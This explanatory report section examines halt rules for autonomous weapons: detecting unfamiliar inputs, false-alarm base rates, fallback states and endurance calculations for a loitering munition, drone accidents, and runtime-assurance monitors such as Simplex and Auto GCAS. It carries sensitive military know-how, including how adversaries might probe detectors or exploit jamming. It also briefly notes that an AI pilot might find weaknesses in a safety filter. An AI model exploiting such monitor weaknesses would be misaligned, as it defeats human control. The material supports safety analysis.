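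An army could also collect images of the area before sending the weapon. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and Robinson, 2024) sorts unlabelled images from a new setting into familiar-looking and unfamiliar-looking groups, then trains a second classifier to tell the groups apart. The sorting came close to the best achievable result in 13 of 17 tests on satellite images. Using this method for a weapon would require recent reconnaissance and would not help with things that appeared after the images were taken.

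### Why most halts may be false alarms

Even a detector far better than these would halt mostly normal engagements if anomalies were rare. Suppose 1 engagement in 1,000 is anomalous, and the detector halts 95 percent of anomalous engagements and 5 percent of normal ones. Out of 100,000 engagements, it would halt 95 of the 100 anomalous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only about 1.9 percent of the 5,090 halted engagements would be anomalous.

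In general, if a share *a* of engagements is anomalous, the detector catches a share *c* of them, and it halts a share *f* of normal engagements, then:

share of halts that are real = *ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

The table keeps the catch rate at 95 percent and varies the other two numbers.

| Anomalous engagements | 5% of normal cases halted | 1% halted | 0.1% halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% real | 8.7% real | 49% real |
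| 1 in 100 | 16% real | 49% real | 91% real |
| 1 in 10 | 68% real | 91% real | 99% real |

Moving to the right along a row is harder than it looks, because a threshold that halts fewer normal engagements usually misses more anomalies. On one reading of Almansour and Tonguz's results, the aerial detectors they tested caught at most 17 percent of anomalies at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. With that performance, only about 1 halt in 300 in the top row would be for a real anomaly. The rates must also be for whole engagements rather than single images. A detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate per image would halt 40 percent of normal attacks if it checked ten independent images before each one.

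Which row of the table applies depends on the conditions of the war. When an army first takes a weapon from desert to forest, a tenth of the weapon's engagements might be anomalous, and most halts would then be justified. After months in the same desert, nearly all halts could be false alarms, and operators would take the next one less seriously.

The rule can be worth having even when few halts are real. In the first example, about 53 halts are false for every real one, so the rule is justified if preventing one wrongful attack matters more than avoiding 53 needless interruptions. Many commanders would probably accept that trade-off for the munition, but not for the ship's gun.

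### Conformal prediction

The right-hand columns of the table require a reliably low false-alarm rate, and conformal prediction is a method for setting one. Engineers first set aside *n* familiar images that they did not use in training, and calculate how strange the detector rates each of them. For a new image, the software then calculates:

*p* = (1 + number of set-aside images at least as strange) / (*n* + 1)

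If 9 of 999 set-aside images are at least as strange as the new one, *p* is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The weapon halts whenever *p* is at or below a chosen limit α. *WATCH* (2025) gives the guarantee as P(*p* ≤ α) ≤ α, so a familiar image causes a halt with probability at most α. This holds for any strangeness score, even a useless one. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of set-aside images, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 of them. An unlucky set can still push the rate above α. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) therefore lowers the limit until the rate stays below target with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

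The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the set-aside images and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Video breaks this assumption because each frame resembles the one before. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which studies robots, addresses this by treating each whole run as one example. With this method, engineers would need at least 99 recorded flights of the munition to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per flight, however many frames each flight contained.

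A change of region or season breaks the assumption too. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses an adaptive version that keeps adjusting to recent data. Over long periods, its error rate matches the intended rate even as conditions change, but a 30-minute flight may be too short for this to hold. An adaptive detector could also adjust to the new conditions it was supposed to report.

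Most importantly, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the data can change drastically while the *p* values still look normal, even when the detector is built using the exact distribution of the data before the change.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

Some anomalies are too slight to show in any single reading but persist over many. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. For each reading *x*ₜ, it calculates how much more probable that reading would be after a change than before it, takes the logarithm, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

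*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log[*f*₁(*x*ₜ) / *f*₀(*x*ₜ)])

Here *f*₀ describes normal readings and *f*₁ describes readings after the change. The total tends to fall while readings are normal and rise after the change. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold *h*.

Suppose the munition compares its two position estimates once a second, and false satellite signals shift the average difference by one standard deviation. An alarm that sounds whenever a single reading exceeds three standard deviations would give a false alarm about once every 740 seconds and take about 44 seconds, on average, to detect the shift. CUSUM with *h* = 5 gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 940 seconds, and detects the shift in about 10 seconds. Doubling *h* to 10 doubles the delay to about 20 seconds but increases the average time between false alarms to about 39 hours. These figures assume that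 the readings are independent and normally distributed.

According to *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), the test dates from 1954, and a 1971 proof showed that its delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025) defines the best method as the one with the shortest worst-case average delay among all methods with at least a given average time between false alarms.

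That result assumes engineers know what the readings will look like after the change. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, tested what happens when they don't. A CUSUM built for the wrong kind of change took 25.8 time steps to react. A version designed for uncertainty took 16.4, but only when its designers had correctly guessed the size of the shift. A method that assumes nothing about the form of the change took 16.7.

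Long periods of normal operation can also slow detection. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) uses a method that accumulates evidence from conformal *p* values without specifying *f*₀ and *f*₁. In its simulations, the ordinary version of this method reacted more slowly the longer conditions had been normal, and restarting the calculation regularly fixed the problem. Without restarts, a munition might be slowest to detect an anomaly near the end of its flight.

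The ship's gun has 25 seconds between detecting a missile and opening fire. If its radar supplies ten readings a second, a delay of 20 readings is two seconds, though the real delay would probably be longer because readings so close together share many of the same errors. If the radar return looks odd from the start, the test could finish before the gun fires. If the oddity appears only in the last second, the gun will probably have fired before the test finishes.

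### Why confident errors escape

CUSUM can only add up evidence that the score contains, and some mistakes don't affect the score. A network trained to tell cars from trucks learns the features that separate them, so it will confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog has truck-like values of those features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for cats and dogs overlapped. Across 14 larger image models, when confidence-based scores were set to pass 95 percent of familiar images, they also passed an average of more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

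Shaya found the same problem in radar images. Networks were trained on 30 vehicle types at the test angle and on ten others only at an angle 45 degrees away. They identified 9 percent of images of those ten correctly and labelled almost 90 percent as one of the other 30 types. Relying on the background caused some of the errors in new places. Particular vehicles appeared in particular surroundings in the data, so a network could name the right one of 40 types 63 percent of the time even with the vehicle blanked out. In new surroundings, accuracy was 23 percent on complete images and 31 percent with the background removed. A network that relies on scenery might therefore fail to detect that a vehicle is unusual if its surroundings are familiar.

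Detectors may also miss anomalies that don't resemble what the model normally relies on. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) labelled foreign objects and marks by colour in 11,355 images from three public datasets. For anomalies that were already hard to detect, detection usually improved when their colour matched the part of the image the model relied on, and got worse when it didn't.

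Detection of unfamiliar inputs improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a difficult test.

An adversary can make detection even harder by looking for inputs that seem normal. Someone who captured a munition, or watched enough of its halts, could learn roughly what its detector accepts and try to stay within those limits. False-alarm guarantees don't protect against this because they describe ordinary, familiar data, and average detection rates from benchmarks may not apply to inputs an opponent has chosen.

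### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether better algorithms and more data could eventually solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar data. They call detection "learnable" if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They proved that no algorithm can do this if every combination is allowed.

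Detection is difficult when familiar and unfamiliar objects can look the same. A tank and a tractor under tarpaulins, for example, might produce identical images. Whether the weapon should treat such an image as familiar depends on how common covered tractors are, which can't be learned from training data that contain only tanks. Even without this overlap, detection is often not learnable, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps and the algorithm has no way to determine whether a gap contains more tanks or something else. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC, a measure of ranking, so using it instead of error rates does not avoid the problem.

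The theorems do not rule out detectors that work under narrower conditions. Fang and colleagues showed that, for a standard type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are far too many possible images for the result to help much in practice. More usefully, they found that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

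*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows how such a detector could work. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, the detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as engineers add training examples. If the familiar data also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

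Whether such a gap exists depends on where the weapon operates. In an empty desert, tanks seen from angles that the training data cover may look quite unlike anything else there. In a farming town full of tractors and trailers, the gap may be too small to use, and an enemy with good decoys can remove it.

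## Choosing what the weapon does while it waits

Designers also have to decide what the weapon does after a halt. A ground robot can stop where it is. An aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs a flight path and drains its battery while it waits. A missile two seconds from impact cannot wait, and it may have no safe option left.

Because most halts may be false alarms, a good fallback state has few drawbacks when nothing was wrong and still limits the harm when something was.

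### Separate permissions for each action

Oktenli's proposal in the Modern War Institute article removes only the actions whose conditions have failed, so a weapon that is no longer allowed to attack could still follow a target, relay data or fly to a designated area. The table applies this idea to the loitering munition, using triggers from the earlier list. "Nominating" means proposing an object as a target for a person to consider.

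| Trigger | Move | Sense | Transmit | Nominate | Engage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two position estimates differ by more than 200 m | Circle only | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a warning about position | No |
| Camera fails a self-test | Yes | Other sensors only | Yes | No | No |
| No operator message for 60 seconds | Yes | Yes | Short bursts | Store for later | At most, targets already approved |
| Person within 50 m of the target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not that target |
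| Time limit reached | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Transmitting needs separate permission because an enemy can use the munition's radio signals to locate it. Nominating targets can be dangerous even when the munition obeys the halt and holds its own fire. If its estimate of its own position is wrong, it could send an artillery battery the wrong coordinates for a tank, and the shells could land hundreds of metres from the tank.

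Oktenli (2026) warned of this general problem two months earlier. Steps that each look harmless can add up to serious harm, and a control that checks them one at a time will not detect it. He proposes making permission depend on the stakes, so that a weapon could collect more sensor data or change position by itself but would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. This would prevent the artillery error only if designers also counted sending coordinates as a high-stakes action.

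### A ladder of fallback states

Oktenli gives the operator four possible outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold, or abort. Aircraft need finer distinctions, because a munition that has aborted its attack is still in the air with a live warhead. The fallback states below are listed from least to most drastic.

| Fallback state | What is lost | Remaining risk | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only targets already approved | Any new target | Civilians may have arrived since the approval | Lost radio link |
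| Hold fire but keep tracking | The attack, if the target escapes | The enemy may shoot the munition down | Person near the target, or sensors that disagree about it |
| Withdraw to a holding area | Sight of the target | People may have moved into the area | Unfamiliar scene, or a wrongful attack by another munition |
| Return | The rest of the mission | A live warhead flies over friendly troops | Expired time limit, or a camera fault |
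| Land or disarm | Usually the munition | Civilians or the enemy may find it | Low battery, or a failing motor |
| Self-destruct | The munition | Fragments fall on whatever is below | Failed steering near the edge of the permitted area |

In a partial halt, the weapon may attack only targets that a human has already approved, which makes an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target the operator had selected even after losing the data link. Without the link, however, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian bus pulls up beside the target.

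Manufacturers already sell weapons that hold fire on an operator's command. Seapower describes the Switchblade 600's "wave-off" function as a way to abort if non-combatants are too close to the target. Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* adds that operators can cancel an attack within seconds of impact and then order another. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a brochure for an Israeli loitering munition, lists an abort function under remote human supervision. These are the makers' descriptions. In each case a person has to notice the problem, whereas under a halt rule a trigger would start the same manoeuvre.

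A holding area works best if someone has also planned how the wait ends. The digital-rights group EFF published a procedure for the RQ-7 Shadow, a small military drone. When communications fail, the drone flies to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" and holds there until they return. If they don't, it goes to a recovery point and lands.

The later stages depend heavily on the weapon's design. Some loitering munitions can fly back for reuse if they have enough fuel. Others, such as the Israeli Delilah, cannot be recovered and destroy themselves after an abort. A weapon that lands in the wrong place may still be destroyed. Task & Purpose reported that when an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, came down in an undisclosed country in 2025, US forces destroyed it instead of recovering it.

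A missile that cannot circle has fewer options. Brimstone, for example, is a British anti-armour missile that finds targets by radar. According to a Precision Strike Association briefing (2006), its attack settings include where it starts and stops searching and when it destroys itself. These settings limit the harm from a failed search, but they provide no way to pause for a human decision.

The ship's gun cannot withdraw, return or land either. After a halt, it should keep tracking the incoming object with its barrel aimed, so that it can fire as soon as a human approves.

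### Lost-link procedures in military drones

Armed forces have long experience with one kind of fallback, the route a drone flies when it loses contact with its crew. In a paper for NASA, Fern et al. report that drones usually fly back to base, where a direct radio link can restore contact, but that procedures vary considerably between aircraft and missions.

Keeping such a route safe takes continual work. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Manual 11-2MQ-9, Volume 3* (2023) calls it the "emergency mission" and requires Reaper crews to check its status at least once an hour and update it for weather, threats, terrain and restricted airspace. On low flights, they must keep updating it so that the drone will not hit high ground if it loses its link. A munition's holding area needs similar attention. A field that was empty at launch may contain friendly soldiers 20 minutes later, and the munition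 can't receive that information if its link has failed.

An aircraft may not follow even a well-planned route. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact during a test flight from a base in Maryland. It was programmed to return, but it flew about 32 km in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington before an operator regained control through another ground station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, according to FlightGlobal. In August 2017 a Predator, an older armed drone, lost its satellite link over Turkey and crashed without attempting its emergency mission, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019).

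In another case, the fallback itself caused a Predator to crash. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), the aircraft's flight computer began to fail on 7 January 2016. After the first warnings, the aircraft automatically loaded its emergency mission, which the failing computer probably corrupted. The computer then reset and lost the command link, and the Predator headed for a false waypoint at a false altitude, descending gradually until it crashed. Nobody was hurt, but the loss came to about $5.1 million. A checked copy of the fallback, stored on separate hardware before take-off, might have prevented the crash.

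A fallback can also depend on the part that has failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash* describes a Reaper whose satellite and inertial navigation both failed. It lost its link and started along its programmed route home, which kept it away from populated areas. But without valid data, its autopilot could not determine the aircraft's orientation, and the aircraft became uncontrollable. "Return to base" is likewise a poor first response for the munition with two conflicting positions, because it relies on the navigation data that is in doubt.

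Crews can be mistaken about whether the fallback is running. In March 2016 a Predator crew believed their aircraft had lost its link and was flying its emergency mission, but the command link had come back with the throttle at idle, and the aircraft descended until it hit the ground, according to the U.S. Air Force. A similar mismatch destroyed a $21.5 million Reaper at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash found that the link failed three seconds after touchdown. The drone applied full power and took off again, as its designers intended. Six seconds after lift-off the link returned, and control passed back to a pilot whose throttle lever was still at idle. The Reaper stalled and hit the runway 15 seconds later. A munition's display should therefore show which fallback is running and what will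 change if the operator takes over.

Sometimes someone outside the system has to carry out the last fallback step. In September 2009, a Reaper on a combat mission stopped responding to its crew and stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. A piloted US aircraft brought it down in a remote area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. A crew that still has some control can choose where the aircraft crashes. Air Force Special Operations Command's *MQ-9A abbreviated AIB report released* describes operators who guided a failing Reaper away from people and buildings before it crashed in 2016.

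All these cases come from accidents, so they show how fallbacks fail but not how often, because a drone that loses its link, circles and reconnects is unlikely to be investigated. The cases also show that engineers have to test the fallback as thoroughly as the attack software, including when the computer is damaged or navigation is unavailable.

### The minimal risk condition of driverless cars

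A driverless car's fallback ends in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The industry standard SAE J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car might brake in its lane or pull over to the side of the road. Some risk remains, since a stopped car can still block an ambulance, and Waymo's stalled taxis added to San Francisco's traffic jams during the 2025 power failure.

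Pulling over caused serious harm in the same city on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about six metres. Staying still would have been much safer, but the software chose its fallback based on that misclassification.

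A weapon can make the same kind of mistake. If its software picks a landing place from camera images and misclassifies a crowd as an empty field, the munition may come down on the crowd. A landing place that people chose before launch avoids this error, although a crowd may have gathered there since.

An aircraft cannot stop and wait the way a car can stop in its lane. It can circle safely only while its battery lasts, so a flying weapon's fallback must also specify how the flight ends.

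### How long the loitering munition can wait

Suppose the munition can fly for 50 minutes at 100 km/h. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025) lists similar specifications, with more than 50 minutes of endurance and a loitering speed of 113 km/h. The munition halts at minute 12, when its two position estimates disagree, and has 38 minutes of battery left.

Suppose first that it can land and fly again. The latest time it can leave the holding area is:

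latest departure = *E* − *D*/*v* − *R*

Here *E* is the total endurance, *D* is the distance to the landing site, *v* is the ground speed, and *R* is a reserve. If the site is 15 km away, the flight takes nine minutes. With a three-minute reserve, the munition must leave by minute 50 − 9 − 3 = 38, so it can wait for 26 minutes. A headwind of 20 km/h would bring the deadline forward to about minute 36.

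After that deadline, the munition can no longer land safely. Reaper crews make similar calculations with fuel. The U.S. Air Force manual defines "bingo fuel" as the level that still lets an aircraft reach its base with the normal reserve. "Joker fuel" is a level, agreed before the flight, at which the crew ends one part of the mission and moves on to the rest. A munition could also use two thresholds, warning the operator at minute 33 and departing automatically at minute 38.

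The commander's clearance expires at minute 30. If the landing site is 15 km away, the munition would have enough battery to wait another eight minutes before starting home, and the commander could issue a new clearance in that time. If the site is more than about 28 km away, the munition must start home before minute 30 to have enough battery, which leaves the commander less time to answer.

A munition that cannot land has a later deadline. If the commander has set aside an empty disposal area 5 km away, the munition needs three minutes to fly there and must leave by minute 44 to keep the same reserve. Once there, it could disarm and crash, or self-destruct.

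In this example, however, the munition's estimate of its position may be wrong. Suppose the estimate could be off by 200 metres at the halt, that the possible error grows by 100 metres a minute, and that the disposal area is a circle with a radius of 1 km. After eight minutes the possible error equals the radius, and from then on the munition could come down outside the circle. The flight takes three minutes, so the munition has to leave within five minutes of the halt, by minute 17. A timer based only on the battery would let it circle for another 27 minutes. The operator can remove this earlier deadline by working out the munition's position from its images, which is a good reason to send them as soon as it halts.

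An attack has its own point of no return. If the final dive lasts ten seconds and pulling out takes two, the munition can still climb away if someone walks up to the tank during the first eight seconds. After that it can only disarm its warhead, if the design allows it, or steer slightly to one side. At the Switchblade's top speed of 185 km/h, it covers about 100 metres in those last two seconds. A disarmed munition weighing 16 kg could still kill someone at that speed, but it would endanger far fewer people than an explosion. Designers have to choose between disarming and steering beforehand, because no operator could decide in two seconds.

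### Whether jamming would buy the enemy safety

The longer a munition waits, the more an enemy gains by jamming it. Oktenli also answers this objection in the Modern War Institute article by arguing that commanders should plan a "useful degraded-mode floor" before the mission. This is the minimum that a jammed weapon can still do, such as following the tanks or moving to a better position.

This reply is partly convincing. If 12 munitions are in the air when the jamming starts, and operators have already approved targets for five, those five can continue under the first fallback state in the table. The other seven can keep the tanks in view. But they need a working link to pass on the tanks' location, so this helps mainly when the enemy is jamming satellite navigation and not the radio. Seven tanks that unrestricted weapons would have destroyed may also survive.

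How long a weapon can wait affects how much protection an enemy gets from jamming it. In the example, the enemy has to keep jamming for 18 minutes, until the clearance expires. Against the Harop, which IAI says can search for nine hours, the jamming might have to last that long if the commander's clearance did too. A transmitter that operates for so long is easier to find and attack. Oktenli points out that intermittent interference is cheaper and harder to locate, so the rules for regaining permission also matter. Better equipment can help too. IAI's brochure describes the Harop as immune to satellite-navigation jamming, and a munition with that immunity would have one less cause of halts.

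Armies under pressure may not accept even this smaller disadvantage. Drones that work without a constant human link have become fairly common in Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It also reports a Ukrainian drone developer's account of a test in which drones had full authority to select and kill targets, though Kyiv has not confirmed the account. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly choose and attack targets by itself, and Just Security describes it as able to operate where radio control is impossible. A rule that halts such weapons whenever the link fails would remove much of their benefit for forces that built them to get past jamming.

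Oktenli's reply therefore works best for a weapon that can wait and whose targets are either already approved or easy to recognise and far from civilians. In a town, refusing to attack on poor evidence will protect some enemy tanks. The reply is almost no help to the ship's gun, because tracking a missile without firing does not save the ship. The crew should not let jamming alone halt the gun, because an attacker could then disable it with a transmitter.

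## Letting a verified controller take over instead of a human

When no human can answer in time, a second machine may be able to take control. In a design called runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor watches a complex, unverified controller and can take control from it. Engineers verify software by proving that it meets its stated requirements or by testing it exhaustively against them. One such system has saved fighter pilots who were about to hit the ground. A similar one could keep a halted weapon inside its boundaries, but it is much harder to hand over the decision about whom the weapon may attack.

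### The Simplex architecture

The classic form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller, a simple backup controller, a monitor and a switch. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). On the loitering munition, the complex controller would be the software that searches for tanks and steers towards them. The backup might only fly in a level circle.

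Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out a version that repeats the same steps in every control cycle, perhaps ten times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "fly straight on".
2. The monitor predicts where the munition would be one cycle later if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the munition safe from there.
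4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise the switch sends the backup's command instead.

The check doesn't depend on how the complex controller chose its command, so engineers can retrain the search software without verifying the monitor again. This would suit an army that wants new software within hours.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the monitor and backup run correctly in every cycle. The 2016 Predator crash suggests that a failing flight computer could corrupt a monitor running on it, so the monitor needs its own hardware.

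Hobbs and colleagues also ask what checks the monitor, since a second monitor would need a third, and so on. Supporters of Simplex therefore try to keep the switching rule and the backup simple enough to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that the backup need not be verifiable in advance if the system checks its proposed manoeuvres during operation. In their case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

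### Switching while the backup can still work

*Certified Control* (2021) defines the recovery region as the states from which the backup can always regain control and stay safe. The system must switch to the backup at the edge of that region. A state includes speed and direction as well as position. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

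The loitering munition has the same problem at the edge of its 5 km box. Suppose it flies straight at the edge at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, and its backup is a level turn with the wings banked at 45 degrees. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of such a turn:

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan φ)

Here *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the bank angle. The radius is 79 metres. If two seconds pass between the sensor reading and the start of the full turn, the munition travels another 56 metres, so it needs about 134 metres in all.

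If the monitor switched to the backup at 100 metres, the munition would overshoot the edge by 34 metres even if the backup worked perfectly. A monitor that checked only whether the munition had left the box would detect the problem too late to keep it inside.

A munition approaching at an angle needs less room. If θ is the angle between its path and the edge, τ is the delay and *m* is a margin for wind and position error, then:

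distance needed = *V*τ sin θ + *R*(1 − cos θ) + *m*

At 30 degrees, the munition needs 38 metres plus the margin. In the head-on case, a tailwind of 20 km/h adds about 37 metres, and an allowance of 50 metres for position error brings the total to about 220 metres. The commander has already ruled out targets in the outer 250 metres of the box, so this limit would exclude few or no additional targets while the munition is searching.

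Attacks require more room to turn, because the turning radius grows with the square of the speed. At the Switchblade's top speed of 185 km/h, the head-on distance is 372 metres before any margin. If a munition dived towards the edge at a tank 250 metres inside it, then broke off with a level turn, it could end up outside the box. The monitor would have to forbid that direction of attack or use a sharper escape manoeuvre.

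Engineers can calculate before the flight which states the aircraft can recover from, or the aircraft can repeatedly simulate its backup manoeuvre while flying. Hobbs and colleagues explain that calculating in advance leaves less work for the onboard computer but becomes impractical for complicated aircraft. Simulation works better when conditions change, but its predictions are less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

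### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

A hard switch between controllers can be abrupt, and control may switch back and forth near the boundary. Control barrier functions allow a gentler correction. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind (*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, 2016).

A barrier function *h* measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In its simplest form, the rule is:

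d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

In words, the margin may shrink each second by at most a fixed fraction, α, of what is left. At the edge it may not shrink at all. The software then looks for the permitted command *u* that is closest to the requested one:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_requested‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Suppose *h* is the munition's distance from the edge in metres, α is 0.1 per second, and the munition flies at 27.8 metres a second. The rule has no effect when the munition is more than 278 metres from the edge. At 200 metres, it may approach the edge at no more than 20 metres a second, so its path must make an angle of 46 degrees or less with the edge. At 100 metres, the limits fall to 10 metres a second and 21 degrees. The munition gradually turns until it flies parallel to the edge.

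This version ignores the munition's limited ability to turn. If the munition flew straight at the edge, at 278 metres it would suddenly have to turn faster than any aircraft can, and no available command would satisfy the inequality. A better *h* would subtract the turning distance calculated above. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for finding such conflicts between safety rules and physical limits in advance, but only for systems described by linear equations. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) builds the barrier conditions into the neural network itself. In simulation, its networks steered a fixed-wing aircraft around geofences, which are virtual boundaries like the edge of the box.

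Singletary and colleagues flew a related method on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. Their software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = exp(−β max(0, *h*))

Control passes from the pilot to the backup as λ rises from close to zero, far from a limit, to one at the limit. The constant β sets how early the backup starts to take over.

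Tests in September 2024 covered 14 test points over five flights, with a pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft flew towards a geofence until the software banked it onto a parallel course. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but the aircraft did not cross it.

The aircraft stayed within its altitude and geofence limits throughout but exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The model also left out wind. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, and it holds for the aircraft only as far as the two match.

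A human flew the aircraft in all these tests. The X-62A can also fly under AI control, and AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relays a report that test pilots used AI aboard it to evade a simulated missile. The Guardrails flights did not show how well the filter would restrain an AI pilot, which might find weaknesses that a human would not think to look for.

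### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has been in service on American F-16s since 2014. It uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict the path of an emergency recovery. When that path comes within a buffer distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

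Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The human supervisor had noticed the danger in time but had no way to take control of the F-16.

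Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system. The laboratory attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying aircraft they still controlled into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service is expanding and upgrading it. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s.

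The designers ranked preventing collisions last among their priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. During development, one pilot warned that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

To define "needless", researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how many seconds were left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the automatic recovery starts with less time than that, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery doesn't count as needless.

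Such a standard would be hard to meet for a weapon's triggers, because people, vehicles and smoke move, unlike mountains on a map. There is also no obvious equivalent of the alert pilot whose timing could be used to define a needless halt.

Auto GCAS must also stay inactive if a system it relies on has failed, which leaves the pilot in charge. The same rule on the munition would leave the unverified software in charge, so the munition should lose permission to attack if its monitor fails.

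### The ASTM standard

Designers of uncrewed aircraft can follow a published standard for this kind of system. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) distinguishes the limits an aircraft must never cross from an inner threshold at which the backup takes over. For the munition, the limit would be the edge of the box, and the threshold for a head-on approach would lie about 220 metres inside it. The munition can cross the threshold in normal operation, but if it crosses the limit, the system has failed.

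The standard requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They should also specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching between controllers. The protection covers only conditions in which engineers have assured that a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can handle it. For example, if they assured the munition's turn only in winds up to 40 km/h, the protection doesn't cover a turn in 60 km/h winds.

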